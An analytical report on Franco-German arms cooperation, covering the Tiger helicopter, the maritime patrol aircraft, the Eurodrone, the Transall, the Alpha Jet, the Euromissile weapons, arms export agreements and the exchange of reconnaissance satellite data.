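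The companies had even less reason to respect the bargain, because they were negotiating over their own contracts, while the two governments could balance one programme against the other. Dassault doesn't make tanks and would have gained nothing from MGCS by giving way to Airbus on the fighter. Rheinmetall had no share in the fighter for France to take away.

It is less clear whether the end of the fighter brought down the tank. Papperger's warning about French cuts came within days of it, and Defence24 wrote that another crisis in Franco-German defence relations might follow. But Macron and Merz had ordered their review eight months earlier, and Vautrin had announced the ten-year delay in April. By then the fighter was also in deep trouble, so French ministers may already have been preparing for a break. Still, the tank had enough problems of its own, above all that the choice of gun was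 unresolved and the two armies needed the tank at different times. The fighter's collapse probably removed the last political reason to deny these problems. On balance, the exchange made both programmes easier to announce but did little to hold either together, and it meant that the failure of one could threaten the other.

KNDS remains a more solid link between the two countries. In June 2026 the two governments agreed that Germany would buy 40 percent of the company from the families that owned half of it, France would reduce its own half to 40 percent, and the remaining 20 percent would go to investors on the stock market. KNDS postponed the listing in July because of volatile markets. According to Warsight, the newspaper Handelsblatt reported on 5 November that Germany had signed an agreement to buy the families' entire half. German budget papers had put the cost of buying into the company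 at more than €8 billion.

The purchase also ends an opportunity for Rheinmetall. Army Recognition had reported that Papperger was interested in a larger stake in KNDS from the German side and in taking over its German activities, which bring in most of its business. Because the two states hold equal shares, neither can direct the company alone, and both profit when it sells a tank with a German hull and a French gun. However, the German government will be buying from a competitor of a company it half owns if it chooses Rheinmetall's gun for the successor to the Leopard 2.

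## The Tiger helicopter, maritime patrol aircraft and Eurodrone

Unlike the joint fighters and tanks, the Tiger attack helicopter reached both armies. France and West Germany agreed to develop it in 1984, although they disagreed about what an attack helicopter was for, and each ordered its own version. A later plan for a joint maritime patrol aircraft lapsed after Germany bought an American one. Development of the Eurodrone, a large surveillance drone built by Airbus under German leadership, continues, but France no longer plans to buy any before 2035. In each programme, one partner eventually took an available alternative. Germany did so after the Tiger had been delivered and before development of the patrol aircraft had begun, and France did so halfway through the drone programme.

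### A helicopter in three versions

In 1984 the West German army expected to fight Soviet tanks on its own territory. It wanted 212 helicopters that could fire guided missiles from behind trees and then withdraw. The French army wanted 140 of a similar anti-tank type, the HAC, and 75 of a second type, the HAP, to escort transport helicopters and shoot down enemy helicopters. The two countries planned to buy 427 in total.

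All-Aero's *Eurocopter Tiger* (2024) describes two basic configurations with about 80 percent in common. The German version and the HAC had a sight on a mast above the rotor, so the crew could keep watch with only the sight showing over the treetops. The HAP had its sight on the cabin roof and a gun in a turret. The common parts included the airframe, rotor and engines. The configurations differed in their sights, weapons and the software connecting them, which are expensive to develop and test.

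The German procurement agency in Koblenz, the forerunner of the BAAINBw, placed the contracts, and a Franco-German office in the same city ran the programme. The French and German manufacturers merged their helicopter businesses in 1992 to form Eurocopter, now Airbus Helicopters. This made rivalry between companies a smaller problem than it later became for the fighter, but Eurocopter still had to meet the requirements of two governments.

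Rising cost estimates nearly ended the Tiger project in 1986, when Germany could probably have bought American Apaches for less. The governments instead amended their agreement in November 1987 and awarded the main development contract on 30 November 1989, three weeks after the Berlin Wall opened. Economics does not fully explain why they persisted. *Flying Tiger* (Krotz 2011), a book on international relations theory, takes the programme as its subject.

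Once the Soviet army had left Germany, neither government wanted to pay for 427 attack helicopters. Sedbon and Jeziorski reported in the trade magazine Flight International that France would cut its planned purchase from 215 to 120. On 20 May 1998 the two governments committed to a first batch of 160, with 80 for Germany and 80 for France (70 HAPs and only ten HACs). An official French answer published by the Assemblée nationale still gave their combined need as 427, with 215 for France. The French figure is hard to take seriously after the earlier cut, but lowering it would probably have started a new argument about how to divide the costs and the work.

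The smaller order made each helicopter more expensive. Each billion euros of development cost adds €2.3 million to the price of a helicopter when spread over 427 aircraft, and €6.3 million when spread over 160. The separate versions raised the price further, because France would have to spread the cost of any features found only in the HAC over ten aircraft.

The programme was also very late. Deliveries to Germany were originally due to start at the end of 1992, but the first Tigers arrived in 2005. Shortly before the governments signed the production contract, FlightGlobal reported that France would receive its last Tiger in 2025, 11 years later than planned. Budget cuts had by then pushed the first HAC back to 2011. Meanwhile, the French army flew the Gazelle, a light helicopter that had entered service in 1973. In a French Senate report, *La situation et les perspectives des forces aéromobiles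 de l'armée de Terre*, Vinçon (2002) counted 265 Gazelles with an average age of 25 years.

Vinçon also explained why the original versions no longer suited the army. Destroying tanks still mattered, but combat helicopters now spent more of their time escorting other helicopters and supporting troops on the ground. He thought a multi-role Tiger looked like a sensible choice. The German version had no gun turret, so a crew helping infantry had to point the whole helicopter at the target, while the HAP had a turret but no guided anti-tank missiles. Defense Industry Daily's *Eurocopter’s EC665 Tiger HAD Helicopters* argues that these gaps severely limited exports, because a foreign army would have to choose between two helicopters that each seemed incomplete.

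A new version, the HAD, combined the gun and the missiles. Spain's order started the HAD project in December 2005, and France then dropped the HAC and reorganised its own order. France later converted many of its HAPs to HADs, and its army received the last converted helicopter in December 2025, 41 years after the first agreement. Apart from Spain, the only export customer was Australia, which decided in 2021 to replace its Tigers with Apaches.

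It is hard to say how much of the cost and delay came from having separate versions, because the end of the Cold War would have shrunk orders and slowed payments anyway. But the separate versions are probably why the programme survived. In 1985 the fighter partners tried to agree on one aircraft and failed over a few hundred kilograms of weight, while the helicopter partners let each army keep its own requirement. Separate requirements meant extra development, weak exports and two fleets that could share only some of their spare parts and training.

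### The upgrade that Germany did not join

By the late 2010s the Tigers needed new sensors, radios and weapons. France, Germany and Spain studied an upgrade together, but Germany stayed out of the contract that Airbus received in March 2022, which covered 42 French and 18 Spanish helicopters.

The German army had struggled for years to keep its Tigers flying, and Germany would have had to pay for some of the upgrade work alone because its version had always differed from the others. The H145M, a lighter armed helicopter, was an easier alternative, and the army ordered 62 in December 2023 with an option for 20 more. Airbus builds the H145M in Bavaria, so leaving the Tiger upgrade did not mean sending German money or jobs abroad.

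France and Spain had to cover the development cost without Germany, their original partner. If Germany had added 50 helicopters to the other 60, the development cost per helicopter would have been about 45 percent lower. France also now expects to upgrade its Tigers more slowly. Its military planning law, *Loi no 2026-791 du 16 août 2026* (Assemblée nationale et Sénat, 2026), sets a target of at least 14 renovated Tigers by 2035, out of a fleet of 67. Germany's absence is one plausible reason for the low target, although the army also needed the money for other things, such as artillery and drones.

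Germany was entitled to stay out of the modernisation. The agreements of the 1980s and 1990s covered developing and buying the helicopter, which Germany had done, but did not oblige either country to modernise it thirty years later. A country can therefore meet its obligations under a joint programme and still leave its partners with upgrade costs they had expected to share.

### A patrol aircraft for 2035

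A maritime patrol aircraft finds submarines by dropping floating microphones into the sea to detect engine and propeller noise, and can attack them with torpedoes. In April 2018 the French and German defence ministers, Florence Parly and Ursula von der Leyen, signed a letter of intent at the Berlin air show to develop one jointly. The new aircraft, called the Maritime Airborne Warfare System (MAWS), would replace the French Atlantique 2 and the German P-3C Orion from about 2035.

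The date suited France, which was already modernising its Atlantiques. The French planning law lists 15 modernised aircraft in a fleet of 21 at the end of 2024, and 18 in 2030. Germany had bought its Orions second-hand from the Netherlands. In 2020 the German defence ministry gave up on modernising them because it had become too expensive and risky, and it expected to retire them around 2025, ten years before the joint aircraft was due.

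France offered to lease Germany four modernised Atlantiques. The lease would have kept German crews on a European aircraft and tied them to French training and spare parts until the joint successor was ready. But the Atlantique was an old design, out of production for more than twenty years, and France had few to spare.

Boeing's P-8 Poseidon, based on the 737 airliner, was available immediately. The US Navy had flown it on operations since 2013, and Britain and Norway, which watch the same northern waters as Germany, had also bought it. In June 2021 the Bundestag's budget committee released about €1.1 billion for five aircraft. Germany later ordered three more, and the first aircraft arrived in November 2025.

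The German government described the P-8 as an interim solution and said it was still interested in MAWS. It may have meant this, but an aircraft delivered in 2025 can easily serve for thirty years, so Germany would not need a successor until the 2050s, about twenty years after France. In 2018 both governments had faced a deadline that would eventually have forced them to agree on a design and divide the work. The 2021 purchase left only France with a deadline, so Germany could wait for better terms or ignore the project.

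The P-8 also had advantages over the French offer that had little to do with the aircraft's performance. It had a known price and delivery date, while nobody could say what MAWS would cost. Germany could also share training and spare parts with other European navies. NATO's adoption of Maven has a similar effect on battlefield software, since each army that adopts it gives others another reason to do so.

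France responded by working on its own aircraft. The DGA paid Airbus and Dassault to study competing proposals, a patrol version of the A321 airliner and a converted business jet respectively. In February 2025 it gave Airbus and Thales a two-year contract to examine the A321 version. The planning law expects only three of the new aircraft by 2035, in a fleet of at least 18, so France will have to pay for development while receiving few aircraft in the early years. Airbus assembles A321s in Hamburg as well as in Toulouse, so German workers may help to build the French aircraft.

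Germany got a capable aircraft on time, but it now depends on the United States for the P-8's software and many of its spare parts. In 2021 it judged this dependence better than going ten years without submarine hunters. It has since been less willing to depend on Palantir, although it also urgently needs a common battlefield picture. Germany could negotiate over MAWS with a finished American product in reserve, but it cannot do the same over Arcadia as long as it refuses Maven. Its alternative is a German platform that does not yet have a prototype.

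### Sixty drones for four countries

The Eurodrone is meant to circle at medium altitude for a day or more to survey the ground and send back data. Armed forces in Europe have mostly used American and Israeli drones for this, particularly the Reaper, which is American. France, Germany, Italy and Spain wanted a European one. Macron and Merkel promoted it at their summit in July 2017, along with the fighter and the tank. In February 2022 OCCAR, acting for the four governments, signed the main contract with the German branch of Airbus.

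The Eurodrone programme is worth about €7 billion. *Dassault questions continued relevance of Eurodrone* (Jennings, 2026) describes plans for 20 systems, each with three aircraft and two ground control stations. Airbus leads the work and, as in the fighter programme, represents both Germany and Spain. Dassault is the French partner and Leonardo the Italian. The last column of the table shows how the orders would be divided if France bought nothing and Germany, Italy and Spain kept to their plans.

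| Country | Main company | Systems planned | Share of orders | Share without France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Airbus | 7 | 35% | 44% |
| Italy | Leonardo | 5 | 25% | 31% |
| France | Dassault | 4 | 20% | 0% |
| Spain | Airbus | 4 | 20% | 25% |

Dassault's position was quite different from the one it held in the fighter programme. Airbus led the project and represented countries with 55 percent of the orders, while Dassault represented a country with 20 percent. The division of work may not match these shares exactly.

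According to Hepher, Siebold and Loeve, in *Dassault, Airbus in new Eurodrone row after fighter collapse, sources say*, Dassault was responsible for the Eurodrone's flight controls and mission communications. This work meant that France, though a junior partner, could gain valuable knowledge from the programme.

### Why the French thought it too heavy

French senators complained in 2019 that the Eurodrone was heavy and expensive, and blamed disagreements over the specifications. The best-known disagreement was about the engines. Germany wanted to fly the drone over its own towns, so it insisted on two engines so that the aircraft could still reach an airfield if one failed. France was then fighting insurgents in the Sahel, where its single-engined Reapers flew over mostly empty land.

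A second engine adds more than its own weight, because the drone must also carry more fuel and needs a bigger wing and a stronger structure. The Eurodrone weighs more than twice as much as a Reaper. Each government had good reasons for its requirements, but France had to help pay for a safety margin it did not think it needed. In 2022 Airbus also chose an engine from Avio Aero, an Italian company owned by the American firm GE, over one from the French company Safran.

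Dividing the Eurodrone programme's €7 billion by 60 drones gives about €117 million each, but the total also pays for development and ground stations, so building one more drone would cost much less. The drone was to enter service in 2025, but Airbus now plans the first flight for 2027. General Jérôme Bellanger, the chief of the French air force, called it yesterday's drone arriving tomorrow because it was five years late, in remarks quoted by Boursorama's *Airbus nous a dit 'dehors'* (2026).

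By then the French were raising a more serious objection, that the drone might not survive in a major war. Dassault's Éric Trappier told the French Senate on 1 July 2026 that it would still have some use over the Sahel, but would probably be "a fairly easy target" for an enemy with working air defences. Trappier was in a dispute with Airbus and had a motive to belittle its product, but the danger is real. Houthi forces in Yemen have shot down many American Reapers since 2023, and Russia's air defences are much better.

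This objection would apply to almost any large, slow drone, including one designed by France. It also matters less to a country that mainly wants to watch borders and shipping lanes in peacetime, which may help to explain why Germany, Italy and Spain have kept their plans. But the delay has made the drone's vulnerability matter more. If it had entered service while France was still fighting in the Sahel, France could have used it for several years in operations that suited it.

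### France stays in without buying

In April 2026 the French government published a revised military plan that cut the Eurodrone from its purchases. According to the law that followed in August, the drone has proved less suited to high-intensity war, and cheaper French drones are appearing. The law removes one Eurodrone from the target for 2030 and six from the target for 2035. The air force had shown interest in one of the cheaper drones, the Aarok, made by the French start-up Turgis & Gaillard.

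The same French law raises planned defence spending for 2024 to 2030 from €400 billion to €436 billion. France had more money for weapons and decided to spend it on ones other than the drone. The German broadcaster ntv linked the trouble in all three of the 2017 projects to French budget cuts in *Airbus und Dassault sollen auch bei Drohnenprojekt streiten* (2026), which is therefore misleading about the drone.

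The decision soon led to a dispute between the companies. Under fair return, often called "geo return" in the aerospace industry, Dassault stood to lose part of its share because of its own government's choice. Hepher and colleagues reported on 11 June that Dassault wanted Airbus to compensate it for some of the investment it would lose. Airbus had no comment beyond an April remark by its chief executive, Guillaume Faury, that the project would very likely continue with "a slightly different setup".

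On the same day, Jean-Brice Dumont, a senior Airbus executive, told journalists at the Berlin air show that little had changed: "we had four nations at the beginning, and we have four nations now". He added that partners in joint programmes often take time to decide when to order (Jennings, 2026, *ILA 2026*). All four nations were still in the programme, but the French plan left no room for an order before 2035, ten years after the drone should have entered service.

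Three weeks later Trappier gave the Senate a blunter account. "Airbus told us to get out," he said, according to Reuters' *Dassault confirms fresh rift with Airbus over Eurodrone*. He added that Dassault disagreed and that relations had broken down at programme level. In March, Second Line of Defense had reported his demand that Airbus accept Dassault's leadership of the joint fighter. He had wanted the leader to be able to pick its own suppliers, but Airbus led the drone programme and no longer wanted Dassault as a supplier.

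The fighter dispute probably made the drone dispute harder to settle. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that the two were separate on paper but linked "psychologically and politically". Unlike the fighter, the Eurodrone was in advanced development, and the companies had contractual rights to fight over. By 13 November Dassault had started arbitration against Airbus, according to La Lettre's *Eurodrone : Airbus et Dassault vont régler leurs comptes devant un tribunal arbitral* (2026).

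In late 2026 France was still in the Eurodrone programme, although Dassault was out. La Lettre reports that the French armed forces are staying and that the break will reduce what they pay. France plans no purchases for nine years and has lost its main industrial role. Staying may let it buy the drone later, and avoids the cost and embarrassment of a formal exit. Germany keeps a four-nation programme, but with fewer certain orders.

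### French objections and German ones

France's experience with the Eurodrone is the closest earlier parallel to Germany's position on Arcadia, with the roles reversed. French officers thought that Germany had shaped the drone around German airspace, and French industry lost out when Airbus passed over Safran for the engine. Germany's September notes contain a similar industrial objection, listing Arcadia's French suppliers. Each country also had domestic companies offering alternatives.

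The French objections were mostly about the Eurodrone itself. Anyone can check its weight and delivery date, and air defence specialists can estimate how long it would survive. German officials object to depending on Arcadia, which would remain a problem even if the software were excellent. They have not argued that it works badly or costs too much. France could in principle have answered its own complaints with a lighter drone from the same partners, but to answer the German complaint it would have to give up some control over Arcadia.

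French lawmakers have the same concern about France depending on other countries that Germany has about Arcadia. Under the planning law, cooperation with allies must not leave France dependent on others to use, maintain, develop or export its equipment. The law also provides for a leading data-processing program so that France no longer relies on foreign ones.

France also had much more say over the Eurodrone than Germany now has over Arcadia. France helped write the requirement, was one of four governments with a vote, and won Dassault some of the most demanding work, but it still ended up with a drone that its air force did not want. German officials can conclude that a junior partner should get its main demands accepted before it signs, and perhaps also that formal rights will not save a programme if that partner stops wanting the product.

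Germany's insistence on two engines for the Eurodrone was reasonable for Germany, but it left France paying for a drone that suited it less each year, until the French orders disappeared. The DGA risks the same result if it fixes Arcadia's main features around the French army's needs and brings Germany in afterwards. Germany could join, attend the meetings and contribute some money while the Bundeswehr equips itself with a German platform. France is treating the Eurodrone in much the same way, so French ministers would find it awkward to complain.

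## Transall, Alpha Jet and the Euromissile weapons

Before they agreed on the Tiger, France and West Germany had jointly built a transport aircraft, a jet trainer and three kinds of missile, and delivered all of them in quantity. These programmes began between 1959 and 1969, when West German companies were returning to work that the Allies had banned until 1955.

| Weapon | French and German companies | In service from | Number built | Other buyers |
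|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transall C-160 transport | Nord; Weser and Hamburger Flugzeugbau | 1967 | 214 | South Africa, Indonesia |
| Alpha Jet trainer and attack aircraft | Dassault; Dornier | late 1970s | 480 | Belgium, Egypt, Morocco, Nigeria and others |
| MILAN anti-tank missile | Nord; Bölkow | 1972 | about 350,000 | Britain, India and many others |
| HOT long-range anti-tank missile | Nord; Bölkow | late 1970s | tens of thousands | Iraq, Syria and others |
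| Roland anti-aircraft missile | Nord; Bölkow | 1977 | over 20,000 | United States, Argentina, Iraq and others |

### Three assembly lines for one transport

Both air forces flew the Noratlas, a French transport that German companies had built under licence. In January 1959 Nord and the two German companies formed a consortium, Transall, to develop its successor. West Germany ordered 110 aircraft and France 50. Nord made the wings and the German companies most of the fuselage. The engines were a British design, the Rolls-Royce Tyne, so the partners did not have to choose between a French and a German engine. The consortium managed the project, and none of its members had the authority that Dassault later wanted over the joint fighter.

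Bonnet (2007), in *Un demi-siècle d'aéronautique en France*, a history by French officials and engineers, writes that fair return was already the custom, with work divided according to the orders that partners placed or said they would place. Under that rule, German industry would have had 69 percent of the work on the first 160 Transalls. Bonnet adds that governments did not always order what they had announced, and the partners then had to renegotiate.

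The two air forces had agreed on a single specification, but they interpreted it differently when they discussed details or looked at mock-ups. Bonnet also recalls German officials defending technical ideas from the Second World War, which failed after long and expensive bench tests. Even the word "compromise" caused trouble, because it sounded much worse to the Germans than to the French. These recollections come from only one side, but from people who thought the cooperation was worthwhile.

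Each of the three companies had its own assembly line. Workers get faster with practice, and a common rule of thumb in the aircraft industry is that labour per aircraft falls by 20 percent each time total output doubles. By that rule, three lines assembling 56 aircraft each need about 40 percent more labour than one line assembling all 168, roughly the size of the first production run. Assembly is only part of an aircraft's cost, but the partners seem to have learned from the duplication. When France reopened production in the late 1970s, it used one final assembly line, in Toulouse.

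The Transall sold poorly abroad. South Africa bought nine and Indonesia six, and Turkey took some second-hand from Germany, while the American C-130 Hercules won most of the market. But the aircraft suited its two main users, Germany and France, which flew it until 2021 and 2022 respectively.

### Dassault leads and Dornier accepts

In 1969 the two governments agreed to develop a jet trainer, the Alpha Jet, and planned to buy about 200 each. The German air force was already training many of its pilots in the United States, so it decided to use the aircraft mainly to attack ground targets. The French and German versions had the same airframe and engines, but the German one had a different nose, its own navigation and aiming equipment and a 27 mm gun under the fuselage. The two versions differed much less than those of the Tiger.

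The governments chose the Alpha Jet's design through a competition, as they had tried to do with the tank in 1963. This time, however, the two main contenders were both Franco-German teams, so either choice would have given both countries work. The winning team included Dassault and Breguet from France and Dornier from Germany.

Dassault, which took over Breguet, became the main contractor for the Alpha Jet. It made the front and centre of the fuselage, and Dornier made the rear fuselage, tail and outer wings. Both companies assembled complete aircraft, and Belgium, which bought 33, had a third assembly line. France and West Germany eventually took about 175 each. In the chapter headings, Bonnet calls the aircraft a technical and industrial success but expresses regrets about the politics and the cooperation itself.

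The Alpha Jet programme is evidence that a German company can work under Dassault, though Dornier could accept Dassault's leadership more easily than Airbus could about fifty years later. Dornier had assembled Italian attack jets under licence but had no combat jet of its own design in production, and the Alpha Jet gave it design work and a share of exports.

### A joint company for missiles

MILAN and HOT are wire-guided anti-tank missiles. The gunner keeps the sight on the tank. The launcher measures how far the missile has strayed from the line of sight and sends corrections down a wire that unwinds behind the missile. MILAN is light enough for infantry to carry and reaches about two kilometres. HOT reaches about four kilometres and is usually fired from vehicles or helicopters. Roland defends troops and airfields against low-flying aircraft.

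Nord and Bölkow began work on the Milan, HOT and Roland missiles in the early 1960s. After mergers made them part of Aérospatiale and Messerschmitt-Bölkow-Blohm (MBB), the two parent companies set up Euromissile to manage and sell the weapons. Customers dealt with one company, while the parents kept their engineers and factories. Both partners already had experience with wire-guided missiles, since Nord had sold the SS.11 to many armies and Bölkow had developed the Cobra.

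MILAN was the most successful of the joint weapons. Infantry in different armies could use the same version of the missile, and Britain and India built it under licence. Large production runs also lowered the development cost per missile. Each €100 million of development cost adds less than €300 to the price of a missile when spread over 350,000 missiles, compared with about €467,000 per aircraft when spread over 214 Transalls.

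The Roland missile went less well. France wanted a simple version that crews would aim by eye in clear weather, and Germany wanted one with a tracking radar that also worked at night and in fog. Aérospatiale led work on the simple Roland 1 and MBB on the radar-guided Roland 2. The partners had hoped to field the missile from 1970, but the French army received its first Rolands in 1977. Development also cost more than planned, and France ended up buying the radar version as well.

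The US Army chose Roland in 1975 and had American companies prepare to build it under licence. The governments had given the companies little early guidance about standardisation, royalties and the use of technical data, and everyone underestimated the work of transferring the technology and testing the result. Costs rose, and the army bought enough for only one battalion. The best-documented part of Roland's cost growth occurred in the American programme, so it is weaker evidence against Franco-German cooperation than it first appears.

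### Why these programmes delivered

Similar requirements helped, especially with the Transall and MILAN. But the French and German armies had also wanted much the same tank in 1957 and still ended up with two different ones. They had paid for rival national prototypes, while the Transall and missile partners worked on shared designs from early on. Starting with a shared design isn't enough either, because the FCAS partners also started with one and never built their fighter.

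The cost of letting each country have its own version of a weapon depends on which parts differ. Separate versions of the Alpha Jet kept Germany in the programme after its air force changed its mind about the aircraft's purpose, and they were cheap because they differed mainly in equipment. The all-weather version of Roland, however, needed a radar that could track both the target and the missile, which was a large project in itself.

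Pairing companies of similar weight is a less convincing explanation. It fits the missiles fairly well but not the Alpha Jet, since Dassault was a far stronger maker of combat aircraft than Dornier. It may have mattered more that the weaker partner wanted to learn from the stronger one and had no rival product to protect.

Euromissile made it easier to sell the missiles, but it didn't prevent Roland's delays or make the two armies want the same version. A joint company also needs orders, and the Cologne company that Rheinmetall, Thales and the two branches of KNDS formed for the MGCS tank has had very few.

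The state of German industry better explains why Germany accepted French leadership. The Transall and the Alpha Jet gave German companies experience that they could not easily have acquired alone, but they needed French leadership less as they learned. By the 1980s MBB had worked on the Tornado, and by 2017 Airbus could claim to be a fighter maker itself. The early programmes thus helped to create the partner that later refused to follow Dassault. Unlike the earlier aircraft companies, German software companies such as Helsing are not rebuilding after a ban and already have products to sell, so Germany now has less to gain from learning under a French leader.

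### A promise not to block exports

France depended on arms exports to keep its factories busy. West Germany was more cautious, and in 1971 it issued principles restricting its own exports. But it also gave up most of its power to block exports of jointly produced weapons by withholding parts, in an agreement with France named after the two defence ministers, Michel Debré and Helmut Schmidt. West Germany signed in December 1971 and France in February 1972.

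In *Question écrite n° 64414*, submitted to the French defence minister in 2014, the nationalist deputy Maréchal-Le Pen quotes the main provisions of the Franco-German agreement on arms exports. Neither government would prevent the other from exporting weapons they had developed or produced together. Each would license the necessary components without delay and refuse only in exceptional cases. She also quotes a French parliamentary report of 2000. According to that report, a country that refused had to let its partner make the missing components itself, but in practice the partners did not use their veto.

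The agreement let Euromissile sell to countries that West Germany would probably not have supplied on its own. Iraq used Roland and HOT in its war with Iran. In the Falklands War of 1982, British troops fired MILANs at Argentine positions, and an Argentine Roland shot down a British Sea Harrier.

The promise became less reliable in the 2010s. Press reports cited by Maréchal-Le Pen said Berlin had held up anti-tank missiles for a Gulf state since early 2014 because their firing posts came from Germany. *L'ombre d'un doute* (Géhin and Quéau, 2021), a study for the Belgian research institute GRIP, reports that Germany also blocked French armoured vehicles for two countries, including Saudi Arabia, by stopping German suppliers from delivering parts. After the murder of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, Germany suspended new arms exports to Saudi Arabia. The suspension held up Meteor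 missiles for the kingdom's Eurofighters, and the French economy minister said joint programmes made no sense under such bans.

Germany had not clearly broken the old agreement. Géhin and Quéau point out that it covered only the seven joint projects under way when the ministers signed it, and did not define an exceptional case. The armoured vehicles were French products with German parts, and the defence minister told Maréchal-Le Pen that the rules for such products were ambiguous. Both countries had since accepted European and international rules on arms exports, but interpreted them differently.

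French companies nevertheless wanted more certainty. *Reworking the Franco-German Arms Export Policies* (Tran, 2019) reports that Éric Trappier, speaking for the French aerospace industry, called for a new agreement because the European market was too small to repay the cost of developing a fighter. A working paper published by Germany's federal academy for security policy (BAKS, 2019) argued that Europe could not combine a competitive arms industry, limited defence budgets and one-sided export bans on joint products, and would have to give up one. The paper also warned of "German-free" weapons, which manufacturers design without German parts to avoid German controls.

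The German government's April 2020 reply to members of parliament, *Europäische Rüstungskooperation und das deutsch-französische Rüstungsabkommen*, lists 15 countries, including Saudi Arabia, for which Germany had approved re-exports through France between April and December 2019. These approvals show that German parts did not rule out a sale. But the list leaves out refusals and sales that companies never attempted, so it can't show how restrictive Germany was.

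### Twenty percent

France and Germany had sought a new arms export arrangement since at least 2016. That year, according to Defense News' *France and Germany aim for export agreement* (2016), they discussed the national content of weapons and lists of acceptable buyers so that the newly merged KNDS could export. Angela Merkel and Emmanuel Macron reached a deal in Toulouse in October 2019 (DW's *Germany, France reach arms export deal* (2019)), and it took effect on 23 October.

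For joint government programmes such as FCAS, the partners must tell each other about possible sales before formal negotiations begin. A partner may object only if the sale would harm its direct interests or national security, and the two must then hold talks. A similar rule covers projects in which companies from both countries cooperate.

Under the agreement, if a company in one country only supplies parts for the other's weapon, the supplier's government must license them without delay when they make up less than 20 percent of the finished system's value. The government can refuse only if its direct interests or national security are at stake. For a French radar worth €10 million, the rule covers German parts worth less than €2 million.

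But the threshold does not apply to the most sensitive goods. *Das Deutsch-Französische Abkommen vom 21. Oktober 2019 über Ausfuhrkontrollen im Rüstungsbereich* (2019), an analysis by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), finds that the excluded goods, which include missiles, tank turrets and combat aircraft engines, essentially match Germany's own list of war weapons. German law could therefore stay as it was. Géhin and Quéau describe the result partly as an agreement to disagree, because the two governments did not settle which buyers were acceptable.

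In September 2021 France, Germany and Spain signed a wider agreement built on the same three rules. The text, published as the UK government's *Agreement on Defence Export Controls* (2025), gives a government that wants to block a sale two months to say so. That government should try to propose alternatives, but it does not have to let its partner make the missing parts. The French parliament understood the old agreement to require that.

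### Consent for software

These rules could also matter for battlefield software. The EU's common list of military goods, the Conseil de l'Union européenne's *Liste commune des équipements militaires de l'Union européenne* (2019), has a software category that includes programs specially designed for military command and intelligence. A platform like Arcadia would very probably fall into that category.

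Software has been a tiny part of this trade so far. According to the German government's preliminary figures, Germany granted 562 individual licences for military exports to France in 2019, worth about €130 million. Only 38 covered items in the software category, worth about €65,000. That category probably leaves out much of the software already installed in radars and other equipment.

If France and Germany built a platform as a joint government programme, Germany could object to a sale only in exceptional cases, whatever its share of the code. If France built Arcadia alone and bought one module from a German company, the 20 percent threshold would apply, because the threshold excludes weapons and their major parts, but not command software. A general-purpose language model or cloud service might not be on the military list.

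The threshold is harder to apply to software than to a radar. Suppose France sells a platform to a third country for €50 million, of which €20 million pays for training and maintenance. A German company supplies the module that matches radar tracks with photographs for €8 million, or 16 percent of the contract. However, the 2021 agreement excludes training and maintenance from the calculation, so the module counts as 27 percent of a €30 million system, and Germany keeps its ordinary right to refuse. The agreement does not specify whether a software update is maintenance or part of the product.

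A later refusal could also do more damage to a targeting platform than to a missile. A country that has received a MILAN can fire it even if the German government changes its policy, but a targeting platform depends on regular updates and would gradually get worse without the German ones. Under the old missile agreement, letting a partner make the missing component meant giving it drawings and production rights. The equivalent for a targeting platform would be source code.

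Germany has its own reason to want a say, because if Arcadia contained only French components, Berlin could not influence which governments bought software that proposes targets, even if German troops used the same system. France hopes to sell military AI outside Europe, so it has a commercial reason to keep German parts below the threshold or leave them out. It also needs foreign suppliers if it wants the European Commission to reconsider Arcadia as a European project.

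## Reconnaissance satellites: national systems with shared data

France and Germany have never built a military reconnaissance satellite together. France built optical satellites, Germany built radar satellites, and since about 2010 each country has been able to order images from the other's. Neither country leads, and they have no joint design to argue about. German officials had a similar relationship in mind in September when they accepted that their platform would have to exchange data with Arcadia.

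The exchange makes sense because camera and radar satellites have different weaknesses. Photographs are fairly easy to interpret, but cloud blocks the camera's view. A radar satellite sends out pulses and measures the echoes, so it works at night and in any weather, but its images are harder to interpret. Suppose a camera satellite passes over an air base once a day and finds cloud two times out of three. If each day's weather is independent of the last, there is a 30 percent chance of having no picture after three days. A radar satellite would show on the first day that aircraft had arrived, and the camera could show their type once the sky cleared.

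### From joint financing to barter

The two countries first tried to pay for each other's satellites. In the mid-1990s they agreed that the German company DASA, later part of Airbus, would take a 20 percent stake in Helios 2, a French optical and infrared system costing 11 billion francs. Germany would lead Horus, a 13-billion-franc radar satellite that was never launched. The deal resembled the later exchange of a fighter for a tank. According to Moxon in Flight International, the agreement came more than a year late because Germany did not want to contribute more to Helios 2 than its industrial stake of 10 to 15 percent was worth. Germany was also reluctant to turn away from the United States, which already supplied it with satellite data.

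France then reached a simpler agreement with Italy at a summit in Turin in January 2001. Italy would build radar satellites, France would build optical ones, and each would receive some of the other's images. According to Statewatch's *France-Italy*, the main idea was to exchange data instead of investing in each other's projects.

Germany joined on similar terms. On 30 July 2002, at Schwerin, President Jacques Chirac and Chancellor Gerhard Schröder signed an agreement to link Helios 2 with SAR-Lupe, a planned German system of five radar satellites. They also said they would invite other European states to take part, according to DW's *Berlin, Paris Plan New Joint Defense Projects* (2002). Each government would pay for its own satellites and choose its own manufacturer, so they had no workshare to divide.

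The exchange still took eight years to begin. Neither system was in orbit in 2002. OHB, the Bremen company building SAR-Lupe, had to study what changes its ground station needed, which interfaces would connect it to the French system, and how much this would cost. In June 2007 SpaceNews, an American trade paper, reported that the exchange would start only after the second SAR-Lupe satellite was working. The fifth reached orbit in July 2008, and the ground stations for the exchange were due to open in July 2010.

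### Ordering a picture

The Schwerin agreement led to a programme called E-SGA, a German abbreviation for the Europeanisation of satellite-based reconnaissance. Its network was to let each country program the other's satellites independently and receive the data, according to Aviation Week's *Paris, Berlin OK Helios-SARLupe exchange*. A French officer would be able to order a radar image without asking a German colleague for it.

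OHB built a SAR-Lupe ground station in France and ran it for five years under a contract worth €7.6 million. Another contract, worth €6.4 million, paid OHB to operate a Helios station in Germany until July 2013. De Selding reported both figures, which are small for military space programmes but cover only operation. France also had to adapt its image-processing software, written for optical sensors, to handle radar data.

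The two sides were to exchange equivalent amounts of imagery. Deciding what counts as equivalent takes some bargaining. In the French-Italian exchange, Italy was to get 5 or 6 percent of the Helios 2 images and France about 10 percent of the Italian system's images, according to a SpaceNews report of about 2005.

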